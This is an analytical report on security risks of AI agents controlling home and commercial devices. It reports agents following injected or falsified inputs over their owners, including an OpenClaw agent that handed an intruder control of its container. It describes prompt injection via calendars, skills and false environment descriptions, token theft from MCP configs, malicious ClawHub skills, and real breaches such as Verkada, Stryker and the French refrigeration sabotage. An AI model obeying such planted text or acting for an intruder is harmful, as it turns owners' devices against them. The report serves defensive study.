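A plan that follows the attacker's wishes may still fail when a machine tries to carry it out. *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap between planning and execution with robots in three simulators. It compared injected commands with a subtler attack that contains no commands but falsifies the description of the surroundings that the model plans from, for example by putting an object somewhere it isn't.

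With the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, injected commands changed the robot's plan in 80% of cases on average but produced the result the attacker wanted in only 35%. False descriptions changed the plan in 99% of cases and produced that result in 46%. Many plans failed because an object was out of reach or an action was impossible. The percentages cover only tasks that the robot completed correctly when there was no attack.

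That gap is probably smaller in a house, because a boiler needs only a command to switch on, while a robot has to find, reach and grip an object.

In one household simulator, GPT-5.6-luna, a newer model than those in the competition, resisted injected commands much better. The commands and the other comparison attacks succeeded less than 7% of the time, but false descriptions produced the attacker's result in 34% of cases. This suggests that a model can learn to distrust commands in outside text and still believe false statements. A home agent relies on similar information when it calls `list_home_states`, and a filter that looks for commands would miss a false report that the house is freezing because the report contains no command.

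Liu and colleagues assumed that the attacker could already alter the description and did not test how. They also tried the attack on a real humanoid robot, which left its set route and walked toward a computer. The researchers typed the description of the room by hand, so the trial shows that false text can move a machine but not how an attacker would insert it.

### Agents that ignore everyone

A low attack rate can also mean that an agent rarely does anything. In *PromptShield Home*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) filmed short scenes in a residence to test whether models could tell a user's command from television speech, text on a screen or people talking to each other. Of the 17 scenes that called for a decision about a device, 14 required no action. Of the other three, two contained genuine commands and one showed a real fall.

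Given only video, Qwen3-VL-30B acted wrongly in at most one of the 14 scenes that required no action, but it also carried out none of the three actions it should have. Adding a speech transcript made it act wrongly in four. All the model setups missed the fall. A system that never acts would have scored 82% on this test, which is why Zhang and colleagues report unsafe actions and completed commands separately. Seventeen scenes are too few for reliable rates, but other tests of home agents should also report both.

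There is still little research on physical equipment. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies of agent security and included risks to physical systems among the open questions. The 22 studies it examined most closely dealt mostly with attacks on a single agent's prompts, memory and tools.

### Does the attack need a chosen victim and a cooperative user?

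The calendar attack seems to depend on a good deal of luck, because the attacker has to know the victim's address, and the victim has to ask about the calendar and then reply in the expected way. Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home* quoted a description of indirect prompt injections as "exceedingly rare". The results above come from researchers and contest entrants, so they show that the attack is possible but not that burglars use it.

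The original attack needed little cooperation from the victim, however. People check their calendars every day, and the victim did not have to open a link, install anything or approve the device command. *AgentSys* (2026) notes that, for agents in general, a harmless request to fetch something is enough if the attacker has planted text in what the agent fetches. Some agents process incoming messages automatically, without any request, and Nassi and colleagues expect attacks on those agents to follow.

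Google's approval step strengthens the objection. An attacker now needs the victim to agree to something the victim never asked for, such as opening a window. How much this protects users depends on whether they read the prompts or approve them out of habit, and Google's statement has no data on that. Rules that stop an agent from operating devices after it has read outside text would not depend on the user's attention.

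Some attackers target a particular person. A former partner, for example, already knows the victim's address, may know which devices are in the home, and may count as a known sender under the stricter calendar setting. Strangers can send the same invitation to thousands of people at almost no extra cost. They can also plant text on web pages that many agents read, as *AgentSys* points out, or hide it in an add-on that many owners install. Nassi and colleagues suggest that a fake restaurant listing on Google Maps could pass an instruction to the agent of anyone who asks for somewhere to eat, though they did not test this.

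The risk rating leaves out the difficulty a stranger would have in guessing which devices a home has and what the owner calls them. The researchers knew what was in their own apartment. Having to guess makes a precise attack on one unfamiliar home difficult, but it matters much less to someone who sends the same text to thousands of homes and doesn't care which ones it works on.

The attacker may also no longer need the victim's reply to time the attack. An injected instruction could make an agent connected to Google Home store an automation that runs days later, when everyone is asleep.

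## What can an attacker do with a stolen credential?

An attacker who steals an agent's Google Home token can list the home's devices and operate them directly, without going through a language model that might refuse. By contrast, an attacker who plants instructions in a calendar has to guess which devices the home contains and hope that the agent obeys. To steal a token, an attacker must first find it, so the risk depends heavily on where the agent stores it.

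### Where agents keep credentials

Many agents keep their credentials in ordinary text files. *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), a review of MCP tools by the security company Trail of Bits, describes two ways this happens. In the first, the user types an API key (a long-lived string that gives a program access to a service) into a configuration file. The application that runs the agent reads the file and passes the key to the MCP server. Claude Desktop has such a file, and on the Mac that Trail of Bits examined, its permissions let every user of the computer read it. In the second, the user pastes the key into the chat, and the application saves the conversation in a log. The coding applications Cursor and Windsurf gave their logs the same permissions.

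A thief can get these files without attacking MCP. Malware can search the usual folders, and a flaw in an unrelated program may let an outsider read files. Another user of a shared computer can open them, and a backup program may copy them to a badly protected cloud account. The owner can restrict a file to their own account, but malware normally runs with the owner's access and could still read it. Trail of Bits recommends keeping credentials in the encrypted password stores built into Windows and macOS instead.

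If other users can also change the file, an attacker can replace the key instead of stealing it. Trail of Bits found this risk in a server for the design tool Figma, where a victim might unknowingly save work to the attacker's account. On a home platform, the same swap could connect the agent to a hub that the attacker controls. If the user asked whether the house was locked, the agent would then answer about a different house.

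Attackers already steal credentials from computers in bulk. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) lists a 2025 attack in which malicious versions of Nx, a programming tool, stole 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. The malware ran AI programs already installed on those machines to help it search for credentials.

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) analyzes data stolen in a similar attack, Shai-Hulud 2. GitGuardian, a company that scans for leaked credentials, found 33,185 different secrets from 6,943 machines, and at least 3,760 of the secrets still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, so an owner who deletes a key from one configuration file has probably left other copies behind. Most of the machines were servers that build software automatically, so these numbers don't describe a typical household's computer.

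### How common is weak storage?

*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) reported that 88% of MCP servers need credentials. About 53% use static keys, which stay valid until someone replaces them, and 8.5% use OAuth. With OAuth, the user logs in to the service and approves the connection, and the service issues a token that can be short-lived and limited in scope. Skverer works for Astrix Security, which sells credential management for agents.

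Skverer's team got these percentages by having a language model read the introductory pages, not the code, of 5,205 projects on GitHub, the code-sharing site. About 30% of the projects were not real MCP servers, leaving about 3,600. The team also estimated that its sample covered about 19% of some 20,000 servers in existence, or 3,800. The percentages therefore probably describe between 3,600 and 3,800 servers, although people usually quote 5,205.

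The model could not identify the credential type for another 26.4% of servers. If all of those used static keys, the static-key share would be 79%. If they all used OAuth, the OAuth share would be 35%. Static keys would still be more common in the second case, so the main finding holds unless the model misclassified many of the other servers. However, the survey measures which credentials servers ask for, and a static key does harm only if someone else obtains it.

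In 2025, GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files published on GitHub, and 2,117 of them (8.8%) worked when it tested them. These leaks happen partly because some popular setup guides have users write the key directly into the configuration file, which then goes online with the rest of the project.

Few of these leaks are likely to let an attacker unlock a front door. According to GitGuardian, five types make up about two-thirds of the working secrets: Google API keys, logins for PostgreSQL databases, and keys for the web search and page-reading services Firecrawl, Perplexity and Brave. None of these is a token for controlling devices. A Google API key identifies a developer's project and does not give access to anyone's Google Home. However, the count could miss device tokens. GitGuardian can test a key for a public service by contacting that service, but a Home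 Assistant token works only at the owner's hub, and the published file may not give a usable address for that hub.

Leaked secrets also stay useful for a long time. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as working in 2022, and more than 64% still worked. Companies often leave a leaked key in place because several systems depend on it and would stop working if it changed.

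Owners can let a company that hosts MCP servers store their credentials, but then one mistake can affect many customers. GitGuardian researchers found a flaw in one such host, Smithery, that exposed a token with excessive access. Anyone who held it could run code on more than 3,000 hosted servers and reach the keys of thousands of customers. The researchers don't mention any theft in their account.

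### Exposed OpenClaw administration pages

OpenClaw has an administration page that the owner opens in a web browser. Jamieson O'Reilly, who tests companies' defenses by trying to break in, warned that if an owner exposes a misconfigured page to the internet, outsiders can read the agent's whole configuration file, including every credential it uses (Krebs on Security, March 2026). He found hundreds of such servers with a quick search.

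MITRE (2026), a US nonprofit that catalogs attack methods, dates the discovery to January 25. By its account, the researcher also typed requests into the page's chat window and got the agent to hand over full control of the container, the closed-off software environment where it ran. An intruder could therefore copy the credentials or tell the agent what to do. O'Reilly added that an intruder can change the agent's replies before the owner sees them. If the agent controlled an alarm, an intruder could switch it off and edit the agent's reply to tell the owner it was on.

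Later scans gave much larger numbers, but they counted something else.

| Who counted | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| O'Reilly, in Krebs on Security | Servers that revealed their credentials | Hundreds |
| Censys, January 31, 2026 | Copies of OpenClaw reachable from the internet | 21,639 |
| SecurityScorecard, February 2026 | Internet addresses with a reachable control page | 28,663 |
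| SecurityScorecard, same research | Copies reachable from the internet | 40,214 |

Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* notes that most of the copies it found required a token before showing anything, so a copy can be reachable without being open to anyone who finds it. The two SecurityScorecard figures, which TechRadar's *'The math is simple'* gives together, are compatible because one address can host several copies. The sources disagree about the cause of the exposure. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenClaw's default settings expose the page, while Censys wrote that OpenClaw by default accepts connections only from the same computer.

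Attackers could sometimes reach the page even when it was kept off the internet. MITRE describes a flaw, reported on February 1, that let an attacker use a malicious link to get to the page through the owner's browser. After one click, the attacker could change the agent's settings and run commands on the computer. The agent's requests for confirmation were weak protection because the attacker could switch them off from the same settings page.

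None of these sources reports that an intruder operated a physical device through OpenClaw. Censys says OpenClaw can connect to smart-home services, but nobody counted how many of the exposed copies were connected to one.

### Using the token from another computer

An attacker can use a copied bearer token by installing any program that supports MCP, entering the server's address and attaching the token to each request. Nothing ties the token to the owner's computer, so Ganesan proposes binding each of an agent's credentials to a key that cannot leave the machine.

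Expiry gives some protection. A Google access token normally lasts about an hour, so one that turns up in an old log is useless. But an agent has to work for longer than an hour, so its software also keeps a longer-lived refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens. Someone who copies the refresh token, client ID and client secret can usually get new access tokens too. The configuration files O'Reilly described included OAuth secrets, so using OAuth would not necessarily have protected their owners.

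Even with a valid token, an attacker in another city cannot connect to a Home Assistant hub that accepts connections only from inside the house. An owner who opens the hub to the internet so that Claude can connect removes this protection, unless a firewall admits only Anthropic's servers.

### Staying in and commanding every device

A copied token stops working when the owner cancels it, so an intruder who wants to keep access needs another way in. With an administrator's token, the simplest way is to create a new account or token, as in the home with 30 devices. Google's five tools include none for adding users, but since November 2026 an agent's token has let its holder create automations. An automation created by an intruder would probably keep running after the owner disconnected the agent, so the owner would have to check the automations as well as cancel the token.

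Sending a command to every device takes little more work than sending it to one. In a home, a short program can go through the device list and send 30 commands in seconds. Business systems often have a built-in function for this, because staff need to update thousands of machines at once. Two large breaches, neither involving an AI agent, show what an intruder can do with such a system.

### The Verkada camera breach

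Verkada sells security cameras to businesses, schools and hospitals, which view the footage through its online platform, Command. The fullest official account of its 2021 breach is the US Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Equitable Relief* (2024), which followed a referral from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. It sets out the government's allegations, not a court's findings.

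On March 8, 2021, an intruder exploited a flaw in Verkada's customer support server, which the company had left open during a scheduled update. The intruder gained a support account with "Super Admin" privileges. Verkada's staff used such access to help customers, so the account worked on customers' cameras as well as Verkada's own.

The account gave the intruder access to more than 150,000 live cameras, including views of patients in psychiatric hospitals, children at play and prisoners in their cells. The intruder also ran commands on the cameras and copied customers' Wi-Fi credentials, which could give access to other equipment in those customers' buildings.

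The account could reach 150,000 cameras, but the intruder used only part of that access. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Verkada's own investigation found that the intruder had accessed thousands of cameras and watched some for more than 90 minutes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Verkada Facing Penalty After Hackers Viewed Sensitive Video Footage* reports that Verkada told the press it had no evidence of access beyond some of the cameras belonging to 97 customers. These statements don't conflict, since 97 organizations can easily own thousands of cameras.

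The intruder went to the press, and Verkada learned of the breach when a news outlet asked for comment. An intruder who stayed quiet might have kept watching for much longer. The complaint alleges that the company had no alerts for new administrator accounts or for failed logins to existing ones. Consultants had warned it about administrator privileges and account monitoring only weeks earlier.

### The Stryker attack

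Stryker makes medical equipment, from hospital beds to surgical robots. It managed its employees' computers and phones with Microsoft Intune, a service that lets administrators remotely install software on a device, change its settings or erase it. The erase command has legitimate uses, such as wiping a stolen laptop.

On March 11, 2026, attackers used that command against Stryker. According to a report by the news site BleepingComputer, which Fixed Intel reposted, they took over an administrator's account and used it to create a new Global Administrator, the most powerful role in Microsoft's business accounts. They erased nearly 80,000 devices, more than 400 a minute, between 5:00 and 8:00 a.m. UTC, which was the middle of the night at Stryker's Michigan headquarters.

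Handala, a hacking group linked to Iran, claimed to have wiped more than 200,000 systems, servers and mobile devices and stolen 50 terabytes of data, according to TechRadar's *Stryker hackers allegedly wiped tens of thousands of devices*. Investigators found no sign of the data theft, which makes the 200,000 figure harder to trust. The figure of 80,000 is more believable but comes from one unnamed source. The two figures may also count different things, since Stryker (2026) confirmed, without giving a total, that the attack disabled virtual servers as well as laptops and mobile devices.

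Analysts cited in *Stryker Cyberattackers Used Microsoft Intune to Wipe Thousands of Devices* (McCann, 2026) concluded that the attackers had obtained administrator access to Intune and used its existing functions, so they did not have to break Intune itself. On March 23, Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) reported that the attackers had also used a malicious file to run commands and hide their activity. This corrected Stryker's initial view, which also appeared in many early reports, that the attack involved no malware.

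Some employees had enrolled their own phones in Intune and lost personal data too. Tom's Hardware's *Iran hacking group claims attack on med-tech company Stryker* cites employees who said they were locked out because the wipe had also removed the app that produced their login codes. An attack on one system can therefore stop people from logging in to others, possibly including those needed for repairs.

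The damage outside the company was indirect. Stryker reported that its medical products were unaffected because they ran separately from its internal Microsoft systems. But the attack interrupted ordering, manufacturing and shipping, and hospitals postponed some operations that needed implants custom-made for the patient. *Stryker results miss after Q1 cyberattack, company sticks with guidance* (Newmarker, 2026) reports that the disruption lasted into early April. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), responded with advice that included requiring a second administrator to approve mass wipes.

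### How far the comparison with agent platforms goes

In both breaches, the intruder gained an account that the central system already trusted, and the devices then accepted commands from that system. An agent platform has the same weakness, since a thermostat can't verify that a valid command came from its owner. An attacker with a copied token can also bypass the agent, so for this kind of attack it matters little that Verkada and Stryker had no agent.

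The accounts differ, however, in how much they give access to. A token for one person's Google Home covers that person's home. The closest match to the Stryker attack would be stealing an administrator's credential for a company's whole robot fleet or chain of shops. To match the Verkada breach, an attacker would have to break into a company that holds access for many customers.

What a thief can do with an agent's token also depends on which commands the platform accepts. Intune let one administrator erase a device because companies need that function, while Google blocks agents from unlocking doors. Neither the Stryker nor the Verkada breach tested an agent platform's limits or involved machines that heat, lift or move things. The Stryker attack hit computers and phones, which technicians can restore, and the main harm at Verkada was to privacy.

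Both cases became known because they were so large, so they can't show how often thieves steal this kind of access. They also don't show whether an agent would resist an intruder who had to act through it, as someone using OpenClaw's chat window does. In the case MITRE describes, the agent complied with the intruder.

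## How can a trusted add-on or supplier expose the devices?

An attacker can misuse an add-on or a supplier's service that the owner has already connected, instead of stealing a token. Even an add-on with almost no access can do harm if it can influence a program that has more access.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority, because that person has misled it.

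Suppose a weather add-on is only allowed to send weather readings to the hub. The hub is allowed to open the shutters, and the owner has stored a rule that opens them once a storm has passed. The hub would refuse a direct request from the add-on to open the shutters, but an attacker who controls the add-on can make it report calm weather during a storm. The hub confirms that the add-on is allowed to send readings, follows the rule and sends the "open" command with its own token. The shutter maker's cloud accepts the token, and the shutters open in the storm.

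The hub could require everyone who influences a command to have permission to give it. That would stop the attack, but it would also stop the rule from working, because the owner wants the weather to open the shutters. Comparing the add-on's weather report with the reading from a wind sensor on the roof would work better. The damage is limited because the add-on can trigger only rules that depend on the weather.

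*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "deputy" for an agent that an add-on turns against its own user. An agent is a more dangerous deputy than ordinary software because it doesn't follow fixed rules. For example, a weather add-on can send the agent a forecast that includes an instruction to open the garage, which is a form of prompt injection. The attacker can then try anything that the agent's token allows.

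### How an add-on gets a home token

Agent add-ons are mainly MCP servers and skills. The owner gives an MCP server such as ha-mcp a Home Assistant token during setup. A skill is a folder containing written instructions for the agent, often with scripts. As Pandey and colleagues explain, users install a skill by copying its folder to where the agent looks for it. The agent then follows the instructions and runs the scripts with the files, network access and credentials it already has. If the agent can already read a Home Assistant token, the owner therefore doesn't need to give the skill one.

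ClawHub is the public registry of skills for OpenClaw. Its *Home Assistant CLI* listing describes a legitimate skill that lets an agent operate alarms, locks, shutters and heating. The setup instructions tell the owner to put a long-lived Home Assistant token in a file that the computer loads whenever a command window opens. Other skills running under the same account can probably read the token. The troubleshooting guide also has the owner display the token on the screen, so it can end up in screenshots and logs.

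Another skill tells the agent to send the token over an unencrypted connection to an address fixed in the skill's instructions, according to ClawHub's *Homeassistant Mcp* (2026). The address is outside the ranges reserved for home networks, so in most homes the request would go to the internet. If a computer answers there, its operator receives the token and learns the home's internet address. Anyone who can read the traffic on the way can also copy the token. Either could then control the home's devices if its hub accepts outside connections. Home Assistant's long-lived tokens last ten years unless the owner cancels them.

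ClawHub's scanner gave this skill a warning in May 2026 but did not classify it as malicious. The author may have published a personal setup, since the instructions also refer to files in one user's folder. Even so, the token would be no safer for someone who installed the skill without changing the address.

Keeping the hub off the internet gives little protection against a malicious skill when the agent runs on a computer in the house. The skill can have the agent send commands from inside the home network, without copying the token anywhere.

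### Malicious skills on ClawHub

Attackers have already used ClawHub to spread malware. The largest known campaign, ClawHavoc, became public on February 1, 2026. The attackers gave their skills names similar to those of popular ones and inflated the download counts, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li et al., 2026). The skills installed programs that stole API keys, browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Publishing a skill required only an account more than a week old.

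Security companies counted very different numbers of malicious skills. *ASTELD* (2026) gives the first two counts below, and *Towards Secure Agent Skills* gives the third.

| Who counted | Malicious skills | Skills examined |
|---|---|---|
| Koi Security, first audit | 341 | 2,857 |
| Bitdefender | At least 824 | More than 10,700 |
| Antiy CERT, by February 5 | At least 1,184 | Not stated |

Koi's count gives a rate of 12%, and Bitdefender's gives about 8%. The companies probably examined the registry at different times while it was growing quickly. Attackers also republish the same skill under new names, and some researchers count every copy. *Technical Report* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious ClawHub skills by hand, counting copies separately, and describes its total as incomplete.

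Most of the known malicious skills offered a harmless-looking task but required the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first. *MalSkillBench* (2026) found this trick in 607 (86%) of the 703 malicious skills it analyzed from public ClawHub repositories. A few large campaigns produced most of the sample, so the percentage reflects those campaigns more than what other attackers might do.

None of these sources reports a ClawHub skill stealing a home token or operating a device, but a malicious skill could easily steal a token stored in an ordinary file.

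### Skills with more access than they declare

A harmless skill can also have more access than its user realizes. Pandey and colleagues examined 6,309 skills from the marketplaces ClawHub and skillsmp in July and August 2026. Half appeared able to run commands on the computer, and 13% appeared able to reach credentials. Only about 5% looked malicious.

A skill's author can list the tools it uses, but only 770 of the 6,061 skills with readable headers had such a list. Of those 770, 59% left out something the skill could do, and on ClawHub the share was 88%. Fernandes and colleagues found the opposite problem on SmartThings, where apps had permission to do more than they did. SmartThings blocked commands an app had no permission to use, but a skill's list doesn't block anything. In at least one major agent, the list only removes the confirmation prompts for the tools on it.

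These percentages are estimates, because a language model inferred each skill's abilities mainly from its files. Human reviewers had not finished checking the skills rated malicious, so the error rate for those ratings is unknown. They read in full 140 of the skills rated harmless and found no missed threat.

*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports a much higher figure, with signs of privileged access in 85% of 64,324 readable ClawHub skills. The detector searched for text patterns, including web addresses, so many of these skills may only mention something it counts as privileged.

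Xiong and Zhang's test of ClawHub's three security scanners is more informative, and it indicates that a clean scan is weak evidence that a skill is safe. The scanners disagreed about 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three had checked, or 38%. The researchers also had two annotators judge 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The best scanner caught 61% of the skills that the annotators thought needed human review, and the worst caught 22%. VirusTotal, whose 66 antivirus engines all cleared the Home Assistant CLI skill, caught 25%. The researchers drew the 180 skills from only 276 whose exact files they could recover, so the rates may not hold for the whole registry.

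### Changes after approval

Even a thorough check protects an owner only while the skill stays the same. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* points out that an owner's approval applies to the skill's identity, not to a particular version. If the skill's author, or someone who takes over the author's account, changes the instructions, the approval carries over to the new version.

In June 2026, the security company AIR showed that an attacker can attack through a skill without changing it. The Hacker News (2026) reports that AIR's test skill told agents to install software for Stitch, a Google design tool, from instructions on a website AIR controlled. AIR got the skill into a GitHub collection with about 36,000 stars and advertised it on Instagram. Scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA passed it because they examined only the files in the package, which were harmless. AIR then changed the web page. AIR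 says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, according to The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*.

Many ordinary skills depend on outside pages in the same way. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, AIR scanned 142,836 published skills and found 17,822 (12%) that refer to at least one outside source of instructions that could change without warning.

Taking a malicious skill off a marketplace doesn't remove it from users' computers. In July 2026, users installed one from the marketplace skills.sh more than 1.7 million times. The hosting platforms removed it within 12 hours of learning about it, but the installed copies remained. Deleting an installed copy may not be enough, because a skill can add text to the standing instructions that the agent reads at startup.

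An MCP provider can also maliciously alter a tool after the user has approved it, which *ETDI* (2025) calls a "rug pull". A server can tell the agent's software that its list of tools has changed, but *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) notes that MCP doesn't require the software to ask the user for approval again.

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *SchemaCaps*, looked at whether eight MCP products ask for new approval when an update lets a tool accept a wider range of inputs. They could determine the behavior of six, and none of those asked. For example, an update to a tool that sets a home's boiler temperature might add an optional field for naming any other device. Old requests would still work, so the owner might notice nothing, but the approved tool could now reach any device in the house.

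Such changes occur in real software. In 604 releases of 39 MCP servers, Ameur and colleagues found 580 tool changes that left old requests working, and 412 of those widened what the tool accepted. At least 76 affected an input that decides, for example, what the tool acts on or where it sends data. A handful of servers accounted for most of the 76, and the sample was not random, so these numbers can't be generalized to all MCP servers.

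To limit the number of approval prompts, Ameur and colleagues propose asking only when a tool's inputs widen, or when the software can't rule that out. For the servers they studied, this would have meant 645 prompts over 21 months, compared with 1,197 for every change to a tool's inputs. They expect that even 645 would tempt people to approve without reading. Their rule also can't detect a server that keeps the same tool definition but starts sending the token somewhere else.

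### The Salesloft Drift breach

Fernandes and colleagues warned that a break-in at IFTTT would expose every user's tokens. Such a break-in happened in 2025 at Drift, an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites. Drift's owner, Salesloft, stored the OAuth tokens that connected the chatbot to customers' other services, including Salesforce, where companies keep sales and client records.

According to Salesloft, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, intruders had access to its GitHub account between March and June 2025. They then entered Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud and took customers' tokens. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) explains that Salesloft managed credentials for its cloud systems in GitHub, so the security of those systems depended on that account.

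From August 8 until at least August 18, the intruders used the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organizations that might be affected.

On August 20, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would cancel the old tokens. The company did not say then that anyone had stolen them (Krebs on Security, 2025). Eight days later, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reported that the intruders had also taken tokens for other services. It advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

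The breach exposed data, not devices, and the intruders did not exploit a flaw in Salesforce. Physical equipment would face the same risk if a company hosted agents for thousands of homes and stored all their tokens, or if a contractor had remote access to many shops' refrigeration. Drift's customers could have declined to connect it, but they had little way to know how well Salesloft protected its GitHub account.

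### The DJI Romo vacuums

In February 2026, a hobbyist named Sammy Azdoufal discovered that the token for his own DJI Romo robot vacuum also gave him access to thousands of other people's vacuums. Azdoufal, who leads AI strategy at a vacation rental company, wanted to drive his vacuum with a PlayStation 5 controller, so he needed software that could communicate with DJI's servers. The Verge broke the story, and Digitpatrox's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor* reposts its report.

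Azdoufal built it with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding assistant. According to Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army* (2026), he used the assistant to decompile DJI's phone app, work out how it communicated with the servers, extract his own token and write a replacement app.

Romo vacuums communicate with DJI through MQTT, a messaging protocol that many connected devices use. Each device sends its messages to a central server, called a broker, under a label called a topic. For example, vacuum 123 might report its battery level under `vacuum/123/battery`. Programs subscribe to topics, and the broker sends them the matching messages. A program can also subscribe to `#`, a wildcard that stands for all topics. A secure broker therefore checks each subscription and lets the owner of vacuum 123 receive only messages from that vacuum.

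DJI's broker did not make this check (DroneXL, 2026). It confirmed that Azdoufal's token was valid and then let him subscribe to every device's messages. The system authenticated him but lacked tenant isolation, the server-side authorization checks that keep one customer's login away from another customer's devices.

DJI said the vacuums' connections to its servers were always encrypted. Encryption protects messages from outsiders on the way to the broker, but the broker was sending readable messages to the wrong customer.

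Azdoufal demonstrated his access to a Verge journalist on February 10. In nine minutes, his laptop listed about 6,700 devices in 24 countries and collected more than 100,000 messages. He had access to more than 10,000 devices, including DJI's portable power stations, which used the same servers. The journalist gave him the serial number of a Romo that a colleague had been reviewing. From that number alone, Azdoufal could tell that the vacuum was cleaning the living room with 80% of its battery left, and he obtained an accurate floor plan of the colleague's home.

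The evidence about cameras and microphones is weaker. Azdoufal said he had been able to control the vacuums remotely and watch and listen through them, and that he had tested this with a friend. DJI had blocked that access by the time of the demonstration, so the journalist saw him open only his own vacuum's camera, without the security PIN. Popular Science reported access to strangers' cameras and microphones as fact. DJI acknowledged a "theoretical potential" for unauthorized viewing of live video. It said nearly all the activity it found came from researchers testing their own devices, with "only a handful of potential exceptions".

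DJI says it found the flaw itself in late January and fixed it with automatic updates on February 8 and 10. Azdoufal doubts that the company found it on its own in January. The first update did not reach all of DJI's servers. About half an hour before thousands of vacuums appeared in Azdoufal's demonstration, DJI told The Verge that it had resolved the issue. The next morning, he could no longer reach any vacuum, including his own.

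DJI's later statement, *Security and Continuous Improvement*, says that two independent researchers also reported the flaw and that DJI's own investigation found no evidence that anyone misused customers' data. DroneXL reported that at least one other flaw Azdoufal had found was still unfixed on February 17. According to DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* (2026), DJI promised him $30,000 for one of his findings.

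Claude Code helped a man who is not a security professional reverse-engineer an undocumented system. It did not create the flaw, and no AI agent controlled the vacuums. Malwarebytes concludes that many more people can now examine connected devices this way. One case can't show how many will, but manufacturers should no longer assume that few customers can.

Because of the missing check, Azdoufal's token gave him access to thousands of vacuums instead of one. Any other Romo owner's token would presumably have done the same, so an attacker could have bought a Romo for about $2,000 and used its token, without stealing anything.

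### What could an owner have prevented?

An owner can refuse an add-on, read its instructions before installing it or give it a restricted account. But Romo owners could not have prevented DJI's server error, and unless they disconnected the vacuum, they had to rely on DJI to fix its servers. A stronger password would not have helped, because Azdoufal used his own token, not an owner's. Malwarebytes recommends putting connected devices on a separate guest network, which helps protect an owner's computers from a hacked vacuum, but the vacuum would still have sent the same messages to DJI. Covering the camera would have hidden the picture, but not the sound or the floor plan.

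In 2024, attackers used a similar weakness to take over Ecovacs vacuums in several US cities. They shouted slurs through the speakers and chased pets with the vacuums. Malwarebytes reports that the app checked the vacuum's PIN but the server and the vacuum did not, so an attacker could bypass the check by not using the app.

The same kind of server error on an agent platform would let a stranger bypass the limits an owner sets. An owner might allow an agent only to read the thermostat. If the platform failed to check which home a token belonged to, a stranger's token could still operate that owner's boiler.

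## What physical damage can simultaneous control cause?

Canceling a stolen token stops further commands but doesn't undo what the equipment has already done. Technicians could restore the laptops erased in the Stryker attack, but a shop can't sell food that thawed overnight, even if its freezers are back at −22°C by morning.

Ordinary commands can also cause damage. Moisture in a freezer turns to ice on the evaporator, the cold coil that draws heat out of the cabinet, and the ice slowly blocks the airflow. The controller interrupts the cooling at intervals to melt the ice, often with an electric heater next to the coil. A defrost normally ends when a sensor detects that the coil has warmed up or a timer runs out. If someone changes the settings that end the defrost, the heater stays on and warms the food.

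If one freezer heats up, staff can move the food to another and call a technician. But if every freezer in the building heats up at once, staff have nowhere to move the food, and if hundreds of shops call for help on the same night, most of them have to wait, as happened in France in October 2026.

### The October attack in France

Many supermarkets run their refrigeration from a web page. As Hindustan Times' *Europe supermarket cyberattacks* explains, a small computer called a controller keeps a chiller or freezer at the temperature staff have set, and a management system links the controllers across the store. Anyone who can open the page and log in can change the temperatures. The pages were supposed to stay on the store's internal network, but many ended up on the open internet. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *French Supermarket Cyber-Attack Impacts More Refrigeration Controllers*,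 shops connect their fridges to allow remote repairs and to meet European rules, which require timestamped temperature records and an alarm for abnormal rises.

On the night of Sunday, October 11, attackers changed the refrigeration settings in hundreds of French stores. Cybernews' *Hackers turn up supermarket fridges to 50°C, threatening millions in food losses*, citing the broadcaster BFMTV, reported that they made the defrost function run nonstop. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Après le sabotage des systèmes frigorifiques, les infrastructures industrielles françaises* (2026) summarizes the official findings, which also describe altered defrost settings. Amir Preminger of the industrial security company Claroty told Infosecurity Magazine that he considers the damage deliberate because nobody starts a defrost by mistyping a number.

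In some stores, temperatures reached 50°C (122°F) for about six hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *French cybersecurity authority warns attack may be ongoing as stores scramble* (2026). At one Paris supermarket, the freezers climbed to nearly 40°C. Near Bordeaux, the attackers reportedly changed a freezer's target temperature from −22°C to 150°C, though a defrost heater probably can't get a freezer anywhere near that hot. A technician saw several settings change every second, which is too fast for a person typing and suggests that a program was changing them.

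An alert at 4 a.m. saved most of the Paris store's fresh fruit and vegetables, though not its frozen food. Other stores may have had no warning, since Outlook India's *Shahid Kaveh* (2026) reports that the attackers disabled automated alerts.

Two supermarkets in Alsace reportedly lost €270,000 of stock, an average of €135,000 each. At that rate, 700 sites would have lost about €95 million. Some sites were much smaller, so the published estimate of several tens of millions of euros is plausible.

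At least 15 fires broke out that night, roughly one for every 47 sites. An attacker who reaches 700 sites can expect several fires even if the risk at each site is only about 2%.

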